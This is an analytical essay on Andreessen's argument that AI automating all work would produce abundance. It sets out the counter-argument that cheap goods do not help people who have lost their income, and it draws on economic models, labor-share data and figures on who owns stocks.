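# Andreessen's claim that AI taking every job would bring abundance, and the objection about who gets the income

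## What Andreessen claimed and what the objection says

Full automation is a state in which machines can do all economically valuable work, even if some people still hold jobs. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the American investor Marc Andreessen argues that ordinary people would gain from it. If machines took over all the work people now do, he says, productivity would soar, prices would fall almost to zero and consumers would be far better off. Many of his critics accept that goods would get cheaper, but they object that cheap goods help only people who have some money, and most people get theirs by working.

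Andreessen created Mosaic, which Shin (2023) describes in *Fortune* as the first widely used web browser. He later co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in technology startups and has a large stake in AI. In January 2026 the firm announced more than $15 billion for five new funds, including $1.7 billion for AI infrastructure, according to Reuters in *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion across five funds for tech startup investments* (2026). The firm says that total equaled more than 18% of all venture capital allocated in the United States in 2025.

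He therefore has a financial stake in how the public views AI, and the newsletter writer Ben Thompson raised this with him in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, a few weeks after the essay came out. Andreessen joked that Thompson's other guests promote their own interests too. He said he wrote the essay because the industry has a duty to explain itself, and because demands for regulation, driven by what he considers hysteria, had reached Washington and Brussels. He is harsher about other people's motives in the essay, where he writes that anyone who takes a salary or grants to spread panic about AI is probably a "Bootlegger," after the smugglers who profited from Prohibition. But he then concedes that impugning motives is not enough and that arguments deserve an answer on their merits, and it is fair to treat his own arguments the same way.

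### The passage on jobs

The essay is nearly 7,000 words long and discusses five fears about AI. Andreessen dismisses four of them and accepts the fifth, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. He addresses the fear about jobs under the heading "AI Risk #3."

Andreessen begins with ordinary automation. He argues that people who fear it commit the lump of labor fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so that every task a machine takes over leaves less for people. In his account, a firm with a new machine makes more with less, and its prices fall. Customers spend the money they save on other things, and the displaced workers find jobs producing them. Pay also rises, because a worker with better equipment produces more, and if his employer will not pay him for it, a rival will.

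Andreessen then considers the extreme case, in which machines replace "literally all existing human labor." Productivity, he says, would grow at an "absolutely stratospheric" rate, the prices of existing goods and services would fall to almost zero, and consumers' spending power would rise sharply. People would want new things, and entrepreneurs would build new industries to supply them, hiring as many people and using as much AI as they could. If AI replaced those workers too, the cycle would repeat from a higher level and bring everyone closer to a "material utopia."

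In Andreessen's account, machines take the "existing" jobs, people move to jobs that nobody has invented yet, and both employment and wages reach record levels. His critics infer permanent joblessness from the premise that AI can do all the work, because they see no reason for the new industries to hire people in that case.

*No Humans Need Apply*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains why the old pattern of displaced workers finding new jobs might fail. Stocking frames destroyed skilled textile work, but cheaper clothing freed money for other purchases, and higher output created work for mechanics, haulers, clerks and merchants. Displaced workers could fill such jobs because each machine took over only particular tasks, and people still had the general mental abilities that the next job required. An AI with those abilities can take the next job too. This argument doesn't depend on the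 amount of work being fixed, so it doesn't commit the lump of labor fallacy. Human wants may well be endless, as Andreessen says, following the economist Milton Friedman, but employing people may not be the cheapest way to satisfy them.

The critics' reading is also uncertain. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, wages rise in the most straightforward model of machines that can do everything. Unless machines beat people at every task by the same proportion, people keep a comparative advantage in something and can gain by trading. Other formal models give different answers because they make different assumptions.

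### Why 8 billion customers do not settle it

Under "AI Risk #4", Andreessen anticipates the objection that if AI takes all the jobs, its owners will reap all the rewards and leave regular people with nothing. He traces the idea to Karl Marx and answers that owners of a technology have a selfish reason to sell it to all 8 billion people on the planet, because the largest possible market earns them the most. His example is Elon Musk's 2006 plan for Tesla, which was to build an expensive sports car, use the proceeds to build an affordable car, then use those proceeds to build a still more affordable one. He argues that Musk would have made far less money selling only to the rich. He says electricity, radio and mobile phones spread in the same way, and that by 2023 Microsoft and Google were offering chatbots for free. He concludes that if AI companies have to compete in a free market, their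 customers will capture most of the value, and he links to a study of who gains from innovation.

Economists call this kind of gain consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid for a thing and what they did pay. Only buyers receive it. Andreessen imagined a reader who supposed that AI had taken all the jobs, and in his reply he treats the people who lost them as customers. He explains why sellers would want to reach them and why competition would hold prices down, but never says where their money would come from. Buying even an affordable Tesla takes an income. The free chatbot is a better example for his argument because a person with no income can use one, though it doesn't provide housing or food.

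He closes the section by blaming present inequality on housing, education and health care, where he says government intervention keeps new technology out. If he is right, this counts against his forecast, because households cannot easily do without these things and their prices would not fall to nearly nothing just because machines could do the work.

### Cheap goods and lost income

Real income is what a person's money income can buy at current prices. Suppose a household lives on $50,000 a year and all prices fall to a tenth of their old level.

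| Money income after the change | Its worth at the old prices | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 (unchanged) | $500,000 | ten times as much |
| $5,000 (a tenth) | $50,000 | the same |
| $2,500 (a twentieth) | $25,000 | half as much |
| $0 | $0 | nothing |

A household whose income falls comes out ahead only if prices fall by a larger proportion. With no income, it can buy nothing unless prices fall to zero. This distribution objection is compatible with everything Andreessen says about productivity, since the economy could grow enormously while people who live by their work and own little became poorer.

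A similar calculation applies to whole countries. The labor share is the part of national income that people receive for their work; the rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of machines, land, firms and other assets. Forethought distinguishes the labor share from real wages, which can rise even as the share falls. In an economy with an income of 100, workers might get 60. If income then grows tenfold at constant prices and the labor share drops to 12%, workers receive 120, twice what they had. If the share drops to 3%, they receive 30, half what they had. A falling labor share therefore supports the critics' case only if growth is too small to make up for it, or if wages disappear altogether. Who owns the capital also matters, because a household that lost its wages but owned enough shares or land would do very well.

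The table also partly supports Andreessen's case. Once prices have fallen to a tenth, the household needs only $5,000 to keep its old standard of living. Abundance makes it cheap to support people who cannot support themselves, and Andreessen made a version of this argument nine years before the essay.

### The 2014 exchange and the 2025 post

In June 2014 Andreessen published his views on robots and jobs as a blog post and a newspaper column, and the journal Policy Options later reprinted the tweets that made the same case. In these, Andreessen (2014) already accuses people who worry about robots taking jobs of the lump of labor fallacy. He also proposes a thought experiment in which machines deliver housing, energy, health care, food and transportation to everyone for $0. Nobody would need an income to get these things, so the thought experiment assumes the distribution problem away. In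 the 2023 essay, prices are "virtually zero," which a household with no money still could not pay.

In his 2014 tweets, Andreessen recommended education, free markets and "a vigorous social safety net" for workers who lose their jobs along the way. He said economic growth would make the safety net easy to pay for, and added that smartphones were putting the means of production into almost everyone's hands.

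The technologist Alex Payne replied with an open letter, which Jacobin published as *Atlas Smug* (2014). Payne wrote that Andreessen had left out the essential question, "who owns the robots?" He argued that owning a phone is not like owning a factory. He had paid for his iPhone in full, but Apple owned its software and the only marketplace for its applications, and could reject his work or take whatever cut it liked. Payne agreed with Andreessen about the safety net but thought somebody would have to decide to pay for it, because most people on the planet still lacked one after decades of rapid technological progress.

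Others made the same complaint that month. Cathy O'Neil's *Marc Andreessen and Al3x Payne* (2014) compares the argument to *Star Trek*, which has machines doing the work but never explains how people came to share the proceeds. The journalist Kevin Drum predicts in Mother Jones' *What Marc Andreessen Gets Wrong About Our Future Robot Overlords* that people without money will live on whatever the owners of capital allow them. These writers establish that Andreessen had shown a safety net would be affordable, but that this gives nobody a reason to provide one. They don't prove that a safety net would fail to appear. In 2023 Andreessen dropped the safety net from both passages.

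Andreessen's 2023 essay resisted the critics' premise that AI would crash wages, but he later accepted that premise, or at least was willing to argue from it. In a January 2025 post on X, he wrote that a world in which AI makes human wages crash is "logically, necessarily" one of soaring productivity and prices near zero, where people would get everything they need and want "for pennies." Landymore quotes the post in *Top AI Investor Says Goal Is to Crash Human Wages*. That headline overstates it, since Andreessen describes what would accompany a crash in wages and does not call the crash a goal. But the post puts both wages and prices close to zero and gives no reason to think prices would fall further than wages, as they would have to for a household living on wages to afford more. Landymore also notes that Andreessen is hostile to universal basic income, a regular payment from the state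 to everyone, whether or not they work, which would be the most direct way to give people the money.

A blog post in reply, *Penniless* (2025), works out what would have to be true for Andreessen's claim to hold. Someone who owns a robot plumber and the materials for pipes doesn't need a plumber, and the plumber doesn't need a wage if he has a robot farmer, land and seeds. But both must own their machines securely enough that nobody can take them away, and a free service from OpenAI or Alphabet does not give them that security. Both also need raw materials, which do not become plentiful just because labor has. Where land or materials make up much of a product's cost, its price can stay high even after the cost of labor falls to zero, so wages can fall further than prices.

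By 2026 other wealthy optimists were attaching conditions to predictions of abundance. *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the investor Vinod Khosla said Musk's prediction that money will not matter by 2036 will come true "only if the politics permits this great abundance." According to *Jeff Bezos predicts AI could let families live on one paycheck* (Murray-Sterzel, 2026), the Amazon founder made a more modest forecast that AI could let families live on one income, which still assumes that someone in the family has a paid job.

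### Whether anyone would be left to buy the output

Some critics go further and argue that full automation would defeat itself, because if firms stopped paying wages, nobody would be left to buy what the machines make. In 2014, *Mother Jones* warned of "an impoverished consumer base." The column *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* raises the same problem, and in February 2026 the research firm Citrini published a scenario in which lost paychecks drag down the wider economy.

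This argument is weaker than the distribution objection, because output is always somebody's income. An economy might produce $100 worth of goods and pay $60 to workers and $40 to owners. If machines replace all the workers and output stays the same, the owners receive the whole $100, which is enough to buy everything the economy makes. They will buy different things than the workers did, spending some of the money on luxuries and investing some. Investment also buys output, such as new data centers and power stations.

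Owners could save the money instead of spending it. Drum listed corporations stockpiling cash among his warning signs, and if enough owners did this at once, sales would fall short and the economy would slump. A fast transition might well cause such a slump for a time. But governments and central banks have ways to revive spending, and the argument holds only if the shortage of buyers is permanent.

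A reader commenting on O'Neil's post quoted a story by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem that illustrates the difference between the two claims. In the story, new machines take the workers' jobs and produce excellent food and extremely cheap goods. The profits go to the factories' owners. The workers are free to buy whatever they want, but they die because they have no money to buy anything.

In his answer on inequality, Andreessen assumes that the owners of machines need a mass market, as do the critics who worry that there would be too few buyers. That holds as long as most people have money to spend. Musk maximizes his profit by selling cars to the whole world because much of the world earns enough to buy them. If most income went to the owners of machines, a greedy seller would make what those owners wanted.

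## What economic models say about income when machines can do all the work

Whether most income would go to the owners of machines depends on how machines and workers affect each other's value. Capital such as machines substitutes for labor when it can do workers' jobs, as a self-driving truck can do a driver's. It complements labor when more of it makes each worker more valuable, as an ordinary truck does for its driver.

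Wages can rise while the labor share (workers' share of income) falls, according to two 2026 papers on economies that still need workers. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, more AI lowers the labor share only if AI and labor are "gross substitutes," which means that firms spend a larger part of their budgets on AI as it gets cheaper. In the paper's worked case, 10% more AI raises output by about 1.4% and wages by about 0.35%, so workers earn slightly more but get a smaller share. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik estimate that the falling labor share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019.

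### Output as compute plus labor

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy under two premises. The first is that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Restrepo defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute, the computing capacity on which AI systems run. For physical work, compute includes energy. Some tasks may still take too much compute to be worth automating. The second premise is that compute keeps growing without limit. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and has sat on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic since May 2025.

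Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, unless the price of that work rises without limit. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows. He concludes that machines will eventually do at least part of every bottleneck task. If only people did such a task, its output would stay fixed while everything else multiplied, and the economy would gain by putting compute into it.

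The mathematics is simplest when all work is a bottleneck. If a computer needs 5 units of compute to do a task, then a person who does it frees 5 units for use elsewhere and is worth exactly that much to the economy. People do whichever work saves the most compute. Output is then

Y = A(Q + C)

where Q is the amount of compute, C is all human labor measured in compute, and A is the output from one unit. In a competitive market workers earn AC and the owners of compute earn AQ. With A = 1 and C = 100, the economy grows like this:

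| Compute (Q) | Output | Labor income | Income of compute owners | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |

Labor income here is real income, so it already includes whatever workers gain from cheap goods. Even if dollar prices fell almost to zero, workers couldn't buy more than before.

Supplementary work does not protect workers from stagnant wages. Hotel staff might keep their jobs indefinitely, but their employers would replace them if their wages rose above the cost of the compute that could do the same work. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) also finds that wages stagnate, but for a different reason. In its model, the economy shifts toward the tasks that people still do, and the data from those tasks eventually makes AI good at them.

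The labor share could take a long time to collapse. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all the world's computers together perform 10²¹. By that crude measure, the computers equal at most 100,000 brains. He also cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴, and all the brains on Earth would add a negligible amount to that.

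### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. In the proof, a representative 1% of the workforce moves into a "no-AGI zone," where they produce things as people did before. The old economy had no compute, so wages made up all of its income, and the zone produces 1% of the old wage total. The rest of the economy loses what those workers were adding, which is 1% of the new wage total. If the old wage total were higher, the move would increase total output. But competitive markets already get as much output as possible from the available people and compute, so the new wage total must be at least as high as the old one.

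This supports Andreessen against the claim that full automation must make wages disappear, because people can still work for one another as they did before. It doesn't support his forecast that wages would keep reaching new records. In the example, output grows by 9,800 and the owners of compute get the whole increase, as his critics fear.

The proof covers only total wages, so some workers' wages can still fall. If compute is plentiful and progress depends on new algorithms, Restrepo finds that a group's wages drop suddenly when machines learn the last task that only its members could do, because their skill is no longer scarce enough to earn a premium. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a response to his chapter, also question the starting point. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no compute at all, but today's economy is already partly automated.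 Some workers already earn more because of computers, and the proof does not show that they would keep those gains.

### When land or energy is also scarce

The proof assumes that compute and labor are the only scarce resources. If production also needs land, the people in the no-AGI zone have to outbid the data centers for it. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails in this case.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economist Philip Trammell uses a simple equation for an economy in which machines can do all the work. In a version with round numbers, land is fixed, so quadrupling the number of workers only doubles output, and landowners receive half of all income. Each robot does the work of one person.

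| Workforce | Output | Landowners | Robot owners | Human workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 100 people and 300 robots | 200 | 100 | 75 | 25 |

Output doubles and human wages fall by half. Landowners and human workers together receive 125, up from 100, consistent with Restrepo's point that total income from everything except compute still rises. He takes some comfort from this because people own the land as well as their labor, but that doesn't help a worker who owns no land. He also expects AGI to increase the supply of land and energy, which would limit the losses.

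Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research organization Epoch AI, takes this argument much further. He treats AGI as an enormous increase in the number of workers. At first, factories and railroads might be too scarce for all of them to use productively, because the world's supply of compute doubles every few years, much faster than a railroad network grows. Faster invention could offset this scarcity, perhaps for many years, as it has offset population growth since the Industrial Revolution.

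Barnett doubts that invention can keep wages up forever. If productivity grew by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, each additional AI worker has less land and energy to work with, and wages fall. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages couldn't stay too low to live on, because people died and labor became scarce again. AI workers need only energy, so competition from them could push wages below what it costs to keep a person alive. Landowners might also earn more from computers than from crops, which would make food expensive.

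Forethought points out that people would still have a comparative advantage in something, but Barnett replies that this only guarantees them some kind of work, however badly it pays. He guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years, though his equations don't predict when this would happen. He also stresses that low wages need not mean low welfare, because people could live comfortably on dividends, government support or charity. He is broadly optimistic that they will, but doesn't rule out their losing their wealth through expropriation or revolution.

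Trammell finds the land argument valid but thinks the effect is weak today, because only a small share of output goes to pay for natural resources. He worries more about investment in workers' tools. Suppose investors can buy either equipment that people use or factories that run without people. As the automatic factories become more productive, investors move their money there until only the most valuable tools for human workers are still worth buying. Wages can then fall toward zero even if land is unlimited. The no-AGI zone would not protect wages here either, since its workers would need tools and would have to match the return investors could get from automatic factories. Wages rise instead if the technology that helps workers improves as fast as the technology that replaces them.

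### Why the owners' gains would compound

In 2013 the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel say they think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated future.

They explain the past using the example of hammers and hands. A carpenter with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as the rich bought more hammers, each hammer earned less. Each pair of hands earned more because hands were scarce relative to hammers. Saving by the rich therefore raised wages and lowered the return on capital, and capital's share of income in developed countries stayed between 20% and 40%.

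A robot that can do all the work doesn't need a worker to operate it. Another robot can therefore be about as useful as the one before, so its owner keeps earning a good return and wages don't have to rise. Trammell and Patel allow that wages might still be very high in absolute terms, but they claim that almost all income would eventually come from capital, and that most people start with little of it.

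If everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, inequality would be extreme but stable. They suggest a Gini coefficient of around 0.95, on a scale where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means one person receives everything. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But people don't all save at the same rate, and rich investors can pay for better advice and buy into private companies closed to small savers. Suppose one family starts with ten times as much capital as another, and its fortune grows by 8% a year while the poorer family's grows by 3%. After 50 years, the richer family has 107 times as much.

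The poorer family in this example also ends up more than four times as rich as when it started. People who own nothing when their wages stop growing have the most to fear, because they can no longer catch up by saving out of rising wages. For the same reason, Trammell and Patel expect poor countries to lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import equipment that makes their plentiful labor more productive.

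Patel had been closer to Andreessen on this question. In a 2023 response to Andreessen's essay, he said that people overstated the risk of inequality from AI. When he shared the new essay in December 2025, he wrote that full automation "will probably lead to ever-increasing inequality."

### Whether the labor share would reach zero

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could greatly raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 70%. But he considers a labor share of zero an extreme case that Trammell and Patel reach too quickly. He says it requires either that machines substitute perfectly for people at everything or that capital accumulates forever.

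Perfect substitution doesn't by itself push workers' share of income toward zero. In the example from Restrepo's model, a unit of labor and a unit of compute are interchangeable, yet workers still receive half of all income when there are 100 units of compute. Their share falls toward zero only because compute keeps growing, so the dispute depends on whether that accumulation would stop.

Albrecht gives a reason why it might. Investors want a return of perhaps 3% a year for waiting, and they have to recover whatever their machines lose in value. Rapid progress makes AI hardware obsolete, so it might lose 30% of its value each year. Investors would then need a return of 33%. If the return on one more machine dropped below that, they would stop adding to their capital and workers would keep part of the national income.

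A return of 33% is very high by today's standards, but robots that could build their own replacements in less than three years would provide it. Trammell and Patel, who cite the same 30% depreciation rate for graphics chips, expect returns under full automation to be many times higher than 5%. Obsolescence is also less of an obstacle than it looks. An outdated chip still calculates as fast as it ever did, but it has lost value because a new chip does more for the same money. This kind of obsolescence would stop if progress stopped, and while progress continues, each dollar invested buys more compute.

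Albrecht is more convincing when he says that land or energy could run short and end the accumulation. But labor's share of income could still fall. In the land example, it falls from 50% to 12.5% because landowners and robot owners take the rest.

The distribution objection doesn't require labor's share of income to fall to zero. Workers with a much smaller share can still be better off than today if the economy grows enough. They become poorer in absolute terms only if something else pushes wages down, such as scarce land or the loss of capital that used to help them.

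### If everyone can have everything

Ben Thompson, who interviewed Andreessen about his essay in 2023, doubts that unequal ownership would matter much. In *AI and the Human Condition*, published in Stratechery in January 2026, he reasons that if robots can do every job, they can do every job for everyone, and people whose material desires are all met have little reason to care who owns the robots. He suspects that Trammell and Patel are really worried about envy.

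Thompson assumes that robots will work at no additional cost. In Restrepo's model, their work always has a cost, because compute is finite and while a robot serves one person, its owner gives up the chance to sell that time to someone else. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also makes the distribution objection in *Dos Capital*, but like Thompson, he is not concerned about inequality as such. He would gladly be a thousand times richer while other people owned galaxies. He thinks a very small tax could pay for that increase in wealth, provided that people still controlled the government that collected it.

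Thompson also doubts that today's property law would survive such a change. Mowshowitz agrees, and adds that Trammell and Patel assume humans, rather than AIs, will keep owning most capital. These doubts are a good reason to distrust forecasts about whose heirs will own the galaxies. But they don't show that people would have an income, since a change in property rights could spread wealth around or take away the little that small owners have.

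Thompson also argues that people will always want things from other people. In 1810, 81% of Americans worked in agriculture, and two centuries later 1% did, as workers moved into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. Machines may take those jobs too, but he expects people to keep preferring human art, company and podcasts. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, develops a similar idea about a "relational sector," where customers pay partly because a human did the work.

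Restrepo rules this out by assuming that enough compute can make up for any missing human touch. He asks who would insist on a human therapist if an AI as skilled as the world's best were available at any hour. Neil Thompson and colleagues answer that it is hard to imagine compute replacing athletes, because human struggle is part of what spectators pay to see.

If they are right, even a mild preference could keep the labor share high. In an example from Forethought, also by Trammell, machine-made goods can give a person at most 10 units of satisfaction, and human work can give at most 1. The amount of human work is fixed at one unit per person. With one unit of machine-made goods each, people spend about 9% of their income on human work. With 5 units they spend 52%, and with 10 units they spend 99%, because they already have nearly all the satisfaction machine-made goods can give.

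Trammell still expects the labor share to fall. The example assumes a fixed list of goods, but inventors keep adding to it, and AI could do the inventing. The original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% as new drinks appeared, even though many people still like it. Human performances also take up an audience's time, and as the alternatives improve, people will give up more enjoyment by spending an evening at a concert. Even if spending on human work stayed high, a few star entertainers might collect most of it, leaving typical workers with a small share of national income.

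## What the record shows about who gains from new technology

Andreessen supports his claim that customers will capture most of AI's value by linking to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), which summarizes a working paper by the economist William Nordhaus. Using American data from 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus estimated that innovators outside farming kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created. The rest went to other people, mainly as lower prices.

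Nordhaus reached this figure with a model of "Schumpeterian profits," the profits above the normal return investors get for tying up their money and taking risks. Suppose a new technique is worth $100 a year to society. He estimates that the innovator captures 7% of that, or $7, in the first year, and that this profit then shrinks by 20% a year as patents expire and rivals copy the technique or invent a better one. By the eleventh year the innovator gets about 75 cents of the $100, and the rest goes to everyone else.

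The 2.2% is an average over very different industries. Drug companies with strong patents may keep much of the value of their inventions, while better weather forecasting relies on public knowledge that nobody can charge for. So we can't tell from the average how much AI companies will keep, though Nordhaus saw some evidence that computer and internet firms kept even less than older industries.

The estimate also leaves out the normal return on capital, which is a bigger problem for Andreessen. A company that buys robots from someone else and rents them out earns that return without inventing anything. In Trammell and Patel's forecast, such returns eventually make up almost all income, which could happen even if inventors kept nothing.

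A patient who would have paid $500 for a drug and gets it for $20 gains $480 of consumer surplus, but that surplus is not money she can spend on rent or anything else. Nordhaus measured gains in an economy where most buyers earned wages, so his result shows how well competition passes gains on to people who can pay.

### The prices that have not fallen

Andreessen says government keeps technology out of housing, education and health care, and this exception also limits how far the cost of living could drop. A household that spends $20,000 of its $50,000 a year on those three would still need $20,000 to live as it did before, even if everything else became free, as long as their prices stayed the same. The family in the earlier example, which broke even on $5,000 when all prices fell to a tenth, would be $15,000 short.

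Andreessen could reply that AI would make these things cheap too if governments let it. That is plausible for teaching and medicine, where much of the cost is people's time. It is less plausible for housing, because machines can build a house but can't make more land in the middle of a city. His prediction of "virtually zero" prices would then depend on what governments decide as well as on what machines can do.

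Overall prices are still rising. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that American hourly pay rose 4.5% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, but only 1.0% after adjusting for consumer prices, which implies inflation of about 3.5%. Productivity rose 2.1% over the same year, close to its average since 1947. The wider economy has not yet had the "stratospheric" growth that Andreessen expects from full automation, whatever AI's effects inside particular companies.

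### A smaller share and higher pay

Workers' share of American output has fallen a long way, and most of the drop in the bureau's main series came after 2000. The series covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about three quarters of GDP. The early 1950s figure comes from Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, and the 2000 figure comes from the newsletter Popular Information.

| Period | Labor share, US nonfarm business |
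|---|---|
| Early 1950s | about 65% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| Third quarter of 2026 (preliminary) | 53.0% |

The latest figure for the labor share is the lowest since the series began in 1947. Levels differ between series, so their figures can't be compared with each other. Autor and Kausik, for example, cite figures that fall from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. That decline had already happened three years before ChatGPT was released, and economists have blamed it on older kinds of automation, globalization, dominant firms, weaker unions and demographic change. AI may be adding to the fall, but the labor share alone can't show by how much.

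The labor share fell 1.6%, or a little under one percentage point, over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a series in FRED, the online database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. But real hourly pay rose 1.0% over the same year.

Autor and Kausik start from a simple identity:

w = λ × (Y/L)

Here w is the hourly wage, λ is the labor share and Y/L is output per hour of work. For the United States, they estimate that when automation lowers the labor share by 1% of its level, wages rise by about 2.4%, because the gain in output more than makes up for the smaller share. They find an effect in the same direction in eleven other rich countries, where the labor share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021. They estimate that this rise held back wage growth.

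The American estimate is based on the assumptions that markets are competitive and that better technology is reducing labor's share of income. If the share is falling because powerful companies charge more or pay less, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too. Their result also concerns average wages, so some workers can lose even if the average rises.

The equation doesn't support extending the trend to full automation, either. For any given amount of capital per worker, wages are highest at some particular labor share. Autor and Kausik think all twelve countries are still above that share, so more automation would raise wages. Below it, workers lose more from a further fall in the share than they gain from the extra output, and at a labor share of zero, wages are zero. Wages should therefore rise as the labor share falls toward that point, so decades of rising wages can't show what happens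 below it.

### AI and jobs so far

Researchers have reached different conclusions about AI's effect on employment partly because they studied different groups. The Budget Lab at Yale, in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), tracked the mix of occupations across the whole American workforce after ChatGPT's release. It found that the mix was broadly stable, with no sign that AI was changing it much faster than computers and the internet had.

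*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford, used payroll records to compare workers by age and exposure to AI. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 16% relative to less exposed workers. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline. Part of the 16% gap can come from job growth among the less exposed workers, so it doesn't mean that 16% of the jobs disappeared.

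Both findings can be right, because young people in highly exposed occupations make up a small part of the workforce. The Stanford comparison accounts for shocks that affect a whole firm, such as a drop in sales, so a few struggling employers are less likely to explain the result. But it can't rule out every other cause. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom hit some of the same occupations, and employers who cut back may stop hiring beginners first.

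If AI is the cause, the pattern fits poorly with Andreessen's account, in which displaced workers move to new work, even though few jobs are affected. Experienced workers may keep their positions while beginners never get the first job in which they would have learned the trade. A count of layoffs would miss those beginners.

The newer national figures fit Yale's answer better than they fit mass unemployment. Total hours worked in American nonfarm businesses rose by 0.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output rose by 2.3%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. So far, companies are producing more with almost the same amount of labor.

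### What investors expect AI companies to keep

Anthropic's finances are mixed evidence about who captures AI's value. *Fortune*'s *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that the company took in $17 billion that quarter but made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Yet investors valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of its first day of trading, November 19, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

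The loss only loosely fits Andreessen's argument that competition passes the value to customers, because much of the money went to the companies that own chips and data centers, which are also capital owners. AI companies also spend heavily on models they haven't released yet, so a loss today is weak evidence about profits in ten years.

The share price depends on how large investors expect those later profits to be. If Anthropic kept only Nordhaus's 2.2% of the value it created, and its whole market value came from that kind of profit, it would have to create about $80 trillion of value, more than twice what the United States produces in a year. Investors must therefore expect either an enormous benefit to everyone else or a much larger share for the company than innovators have usually kept.

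Investors in AI companies could be wrong. Nordhaus studied a similar case from the 1990s, when the value of computer, software and telecommunications companies rose by around $6 trillion in five years. To justify that rise, innovators would have had to keep about 90% of the benefits of their innovations. His estimate of the share they could keep justified a rise of only $400 billion, and he suspected that overestimating this share helped to inflate the bubble. A crash in AI shares would hurt their owners, but it might show that Andreessen was right that customers would benefit.

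### Who owns the shares

If investors are right, the gains go first to people who own shares. The richest 1% of American households held 50.9% of household-owned shares and mutual funds in the second quarter of 2026, worth nearly $33 trillion, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). The bottom half held 0.6%. *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5 American* (Liverance, 2026) reports that the top tenth holds 88% and the next 40% holds 11%. These Federal Reserve figures exclude pensions and retirement accounts, where many middle-class families keep their shares, but including retirement accounts only lowers the top tenth's portion to about 82%.

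The bottom half's share of stocks and mutual funds is tiny, and it probably didn't collapse in 2026, although the published numbers might make it look that way. FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Bottom* (2026), last updated in June, still listed it at 1.1% for the first quarter. The Federal Reserve surveys families in detail only every three years and estimates the quarters in between, according to its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*, so some of the change may be a revision.

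With about 130 million households in the country, the bottom half's 0.6% averages roughly $6,000 per household. At a return of 5% a year, that earns $300. To replace a $50,000 wage at the same return, a family would need $1 million. Liverance calculates that 21.5% of American families have a net worth of at least that much, but this includes their homes, which many would still need to live in. Share prices could rise a great deal under full automation, but with consumer prices unchanged, they would have to rise more than 150-fold for the average holding in the bottom half to replace that wage. If living costs fell to a tenth of their current level, about a 17-fold rise would be enough.

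*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) presents a model in which ownership also affects whether automation makes households richer overall. Firms that automate earn extra profits, and households receive part of them through the assets they own. In the pessimistic scenario, automation cuts paid work for low-skilled people by around 80%, makes old equipment obsolete and leaves ownership concentrated. Total consumption is then lower than it would have been without automation. With broader ownership, larger productivity gains and less obsolescence, consumption rises.

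Bayraktar's rough comparison with current American data places the United States near the boundary between his two main scenarios. That result deserves little weight, because he chose several of the pessimistic assumptions as a stress test rather than estimating them. The two scenarios also differ in other conditions besides ownership, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference in outcomes is due to ownership. The model does show how productivity could rise while household consumption falls, a possibility Andreessen's account of automation leaves out.

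All these figures come from economies that still need human labor. The consumers in Nordhaus's study could pay for cheaper goods because employers needed most of them, and workers who lost one job could look for another that machines couldn't do. The wage gains that Autor and Kausik report also come from a period when employers still needed people to run and complement the machines. The ownership figures are the most useful guide to where people would stand if full automation arrived soon, because they show what families would have left without their wages.

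## Whether people could secure a share once their labor is not needed

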